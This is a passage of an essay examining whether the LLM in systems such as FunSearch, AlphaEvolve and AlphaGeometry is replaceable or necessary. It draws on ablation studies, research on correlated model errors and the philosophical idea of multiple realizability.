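StarCoder did worse than Codey, but its solutions were still large enough to improve on the best earlier result for cap sets. Codey had two successful runs and StarCoder had none, which is a small difference. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the ten runs, Codey would have had both 22% of the time. Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded that the choice of LLM matters little as long as the model has been trained on enough code.

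Later systems also work with a range of models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports good results with six LLMs using the same settings. One test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. CodeEvolve reached 2.63598 with an open model of 30 billion parameters and 2.63597 with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, while AlphaEvolve had reached 2.63586. These results are so close, however, that the problem may not allow a better model to score noticeably higher. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which tests a new version of FunSearch on three problems, found that cheap and expensive models sometimes gave similar results, and recommends using several. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) chooses among LLMs during a run according to how well each has performed so far.

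FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improves as its LLM improves, and that it did clearly worse on matrix multiplication with only a small model. This may be because many models can write a ten-line function about equally well, but differ more in how well they revise hundreds of lines. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the same harness also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Whether two LLMs are interchangeable therefore depends on how hard a task the system gives them.

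LLMs also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

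Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of all mistakes on each question went to the same wrong answer, two models that erred independently would still agree 59% of the time. The figures show that a second model is often a poor check on the first, but they don't prove that the models reason alike. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings were unrelated, that would happen to only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, though firms should agree to some extent because some applicants fit a job better than others.

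No model leads for long, either. A new model took the best score on ARC-AGI-3 at least twice between March and September 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. On either estimate, a developer who lost access to the best closed model could replace it fairly soon with an open one of similar ability.

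### Something else in the LLM's place

Replacing the LLM with random changes hurt FunSearch much more than switching to StarCoder did. The random version altered programs by inserting, deleting or changing single operations. Even after more than 50 million programs, over 20 times as many as in the LLM runs, it never came within 240 members of the complete solution. It also took a lot of work to build, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried to make sure it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs and kept finding cases they had to add by hand. Still, the random version did better than they expected, so the evaluator and the fixed program must have contributed a good deal too.

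FunSearch's developers also tried an ordinary solver for logical constraints, running 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours. It solved only the smallest of five related problems, or three of the five when given extra constraints that people had worked out. FunSearch solved four without such help. It solved the fifth after its developers noticed a symmetry in one of its solutions and restricted the search to symmetric ones.

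*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, a 2024 paper on the philosophy of mathematics, asks whether results like these show that the LLM "understood" something about cap sets. It points out that the LLM came up with the winning program only through a form of trial and error. But the random version also used trial and error, with many more trials, so the LLM's proposals must have been better than random ones. That is enough to make the LLM a component of FunSearch, whether or not it understood anything.

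An experiment on finding formulas that fit data gave a similar result. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM revises candidate formulas. The experiment replaced the LLM with a standard operator that swaps a random part of a formula for another random expression. Averaged over five runs, the resulting formulas were less accurate on both datasets tested, which described oscillating systems. One likely reason is that the LLM was trained on text about springs and friction, so it tends to propose terms that belong in the equations for such systems.

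An LLM doesn't always outperform other search methods. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly changes earlier candidates, beat the LLM on one measure but missed the codes that offered the most protection. The comparison is rough because the two searches had different budgets and feedback. The genetic algorithm also used the LLM search's way of representing codes, so it did not completely replace the LLM search.

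The best case for doing without a language model comes from geometry. AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, combines a language model that suggests extra points to add to a diagram with a program that derives everything it can from the result. For example, adding the midpoint of the third side helps prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. A line from the midpoint to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and therefore matching angles. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, added points at random instead of using a language model. Their system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, against 24 for AlphaGeometry by their count. It solved 28 when it favoured promising points, such as those where three or more lines meet.

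Duan and colleagues also made the deduction program about 20 times faster, so their system could try more points. This probably explains part of the result. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported solving only 18 problems when they used simple rules to add points. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version with several language models solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. But its deduction program had also improved, so this gain isn't all due to the language models.

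Still, on many problems, adding random points to the diagram works as well as using AlphaGeometry's language model to choose them. That model was trained only on artificial geometry problems, so it was much narrower than a chatbot. The system without it also can't take problems written in ordinary language. To prepare a larger set of problems, Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate them into the system's notation. Software could confirm fewer than 20% of the translations, and people had to correct the rest, except for problems the notation couldn't express. Replacing the language model therefore made little difference to the system's performance in geometry, but the system still depended on GPT-4o and people to interpret the questions.

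### Replaceable parts and necessary parts

A surgeon can replace a heart and an engineer can replace a transistor, but people still need hearts and today's computers still need transistors. So a part can be replaceable and still necessary. These examples are less useful for understanding generality, because having a heart does not explain why a person is intelligent.

A better example is an interpreter at a meeting between two diplomats who share no language. The agency can send a different interpreter the next day without affecting the talks, but the diplomats' ability to understand each other still comes from the interpreter. The replacement shows only that this ability comes from what the two interpreters have in common, their knowledge of both languages, and not from anything peculiar to one of them.

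The same reasoning applies to LLMs. If a system works equally well with Claude and with GPT, its abilities don't depend on anything peculiar to either, but they may well depend on what both models learned from similar text by similar methods. The similarities that Kim and colleagues found fit this explanation. They also mean that one LLM won't reliably fix another's failures. Switching models won't give an assistant lasting memory, for example, because current LLMs all lack it.

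The objection would also prove too much, because it would apply to the evolutionary part of such systems as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) kept the LLM and replaced the evolutionary part with two much simpler methods. One asked the LLM for many separate programs and kept the best. The other showed the LLM a random selection of its earlier working programs. With a budget of $20 a problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, the system built by Lange and colleagues, on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

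Evolution did make a difference in the ablations of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and stronger model that may have depended less on evolution. But even if evolution is replaceable in some of these systems, it can still have contributed to their discoveries. Otherwise the LLM, which is also replaceable, would have contributed nothing either, and the evaluator would have had no programs to score.

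No particular evaluator is indispensable either, but a bad one can ruin the search. The search by Cruz-Benito and colleagues at first settled on quantum codes that seemed to store a lot of information but gave no useful protection. The usual method of estimating a code's strength missed this weakness even after 1.5 million trials, while an exact method found it in under a second.

People also did work that the software didn't replace. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, the best result improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, whichever search method they used. Before that, all the methods together had improved the published figure only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Their contribution is a better argument against giving an LLM sole credit for a discovery than the fact that another LLM could have taken its place.

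### The same ability in different materials

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about minds since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different nervous system. On this view, a state counts as pain because of its role, such as what causes it and what it makes the animal do. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical systems can fill the same role. Clocks are a simple example, since a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time.

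If general intelligence is multiply realizable, then an AGI doesn't have to contain an LLM. People are good evidence for this, because they are generally intelligent without one. But it doesn't follow that an LLM contributes nothing to a system that contains one. A grandfather clock keeps time because of its pendulum, even though quartz watches keep time without one. Claim B, that an LLM can be a component of an AGI, doesn't require every possible AGI to have one.

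Two realizations can also be less different than they seem. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro pointed out in 2000 that two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, pull corks in the same way, while a corkscrew with a different mechanism pulls them differently. Most leading LLMs share a basic design and method of training, so exchanging one for another is more like changing the metal than the mechanism. Exchanging an LLM for a system that reasons with explicit rules would change the mechanism.

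### What would show that LLMs are dispensable

In a convincing test, engineers would take a system that uses an LLM to do many kinds of work and replace the LLM with a different kind of component. They would leave the other parts alone and give both versions the same budget. They would then test both on a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody had prepared for. If the new version did as well as the original, that system would not need an LLM.

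The engineers would have to rule out hidden help. If the replacement had learned from an LLM's answers, or used a program that an LLM had written, the system would still depend partly on an LLM's work. AlphaEvolve, for instance, found a short rule for assigning jobs to computers that now recovers about 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. The rule runs without an LLM, but that doesn't show that Google could have found it without one. The engineers would also have to rule out human help, because a planner that needs an engineer to describe every new problem has replaced only part of what an LLM can do.

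A person could in principle replace the LLM in FunSearch. Finding the complete solution took about two million programs. At five minutes each, a person would need roughly 80 working years, though a good mathematician would surely need far fewer attempts. Because a person already has general intelligence, replacing the LLM with one would show only that the same ability has another source, not that the LLM contributed nothing.

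None of the ablations described above comes close to the full test, because each covers a narrow kind of problem. Random points can replace a language model in geometry, a planner can replace one for stacking blocks, and a database can replace one for looking up addresses. This doesn't show that any single replacement would work for all these tasks. Engineers could combine many specialized programs, but the combination would also need a component to interpret new requests, choose the right program and cope when none fits, and at present that component is usually an LLM.

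The objection does succeed against claims about individual products. If a rival's model would do equally well in the same system, there is no special reason to credit GPT-6 Astra with creating AGI, even if the system needs an LLM. The need for that kind of model would remain if new products replaced all the current ones, but the system could stop needing Astra in particular as soon as another company released a model of similar ability.
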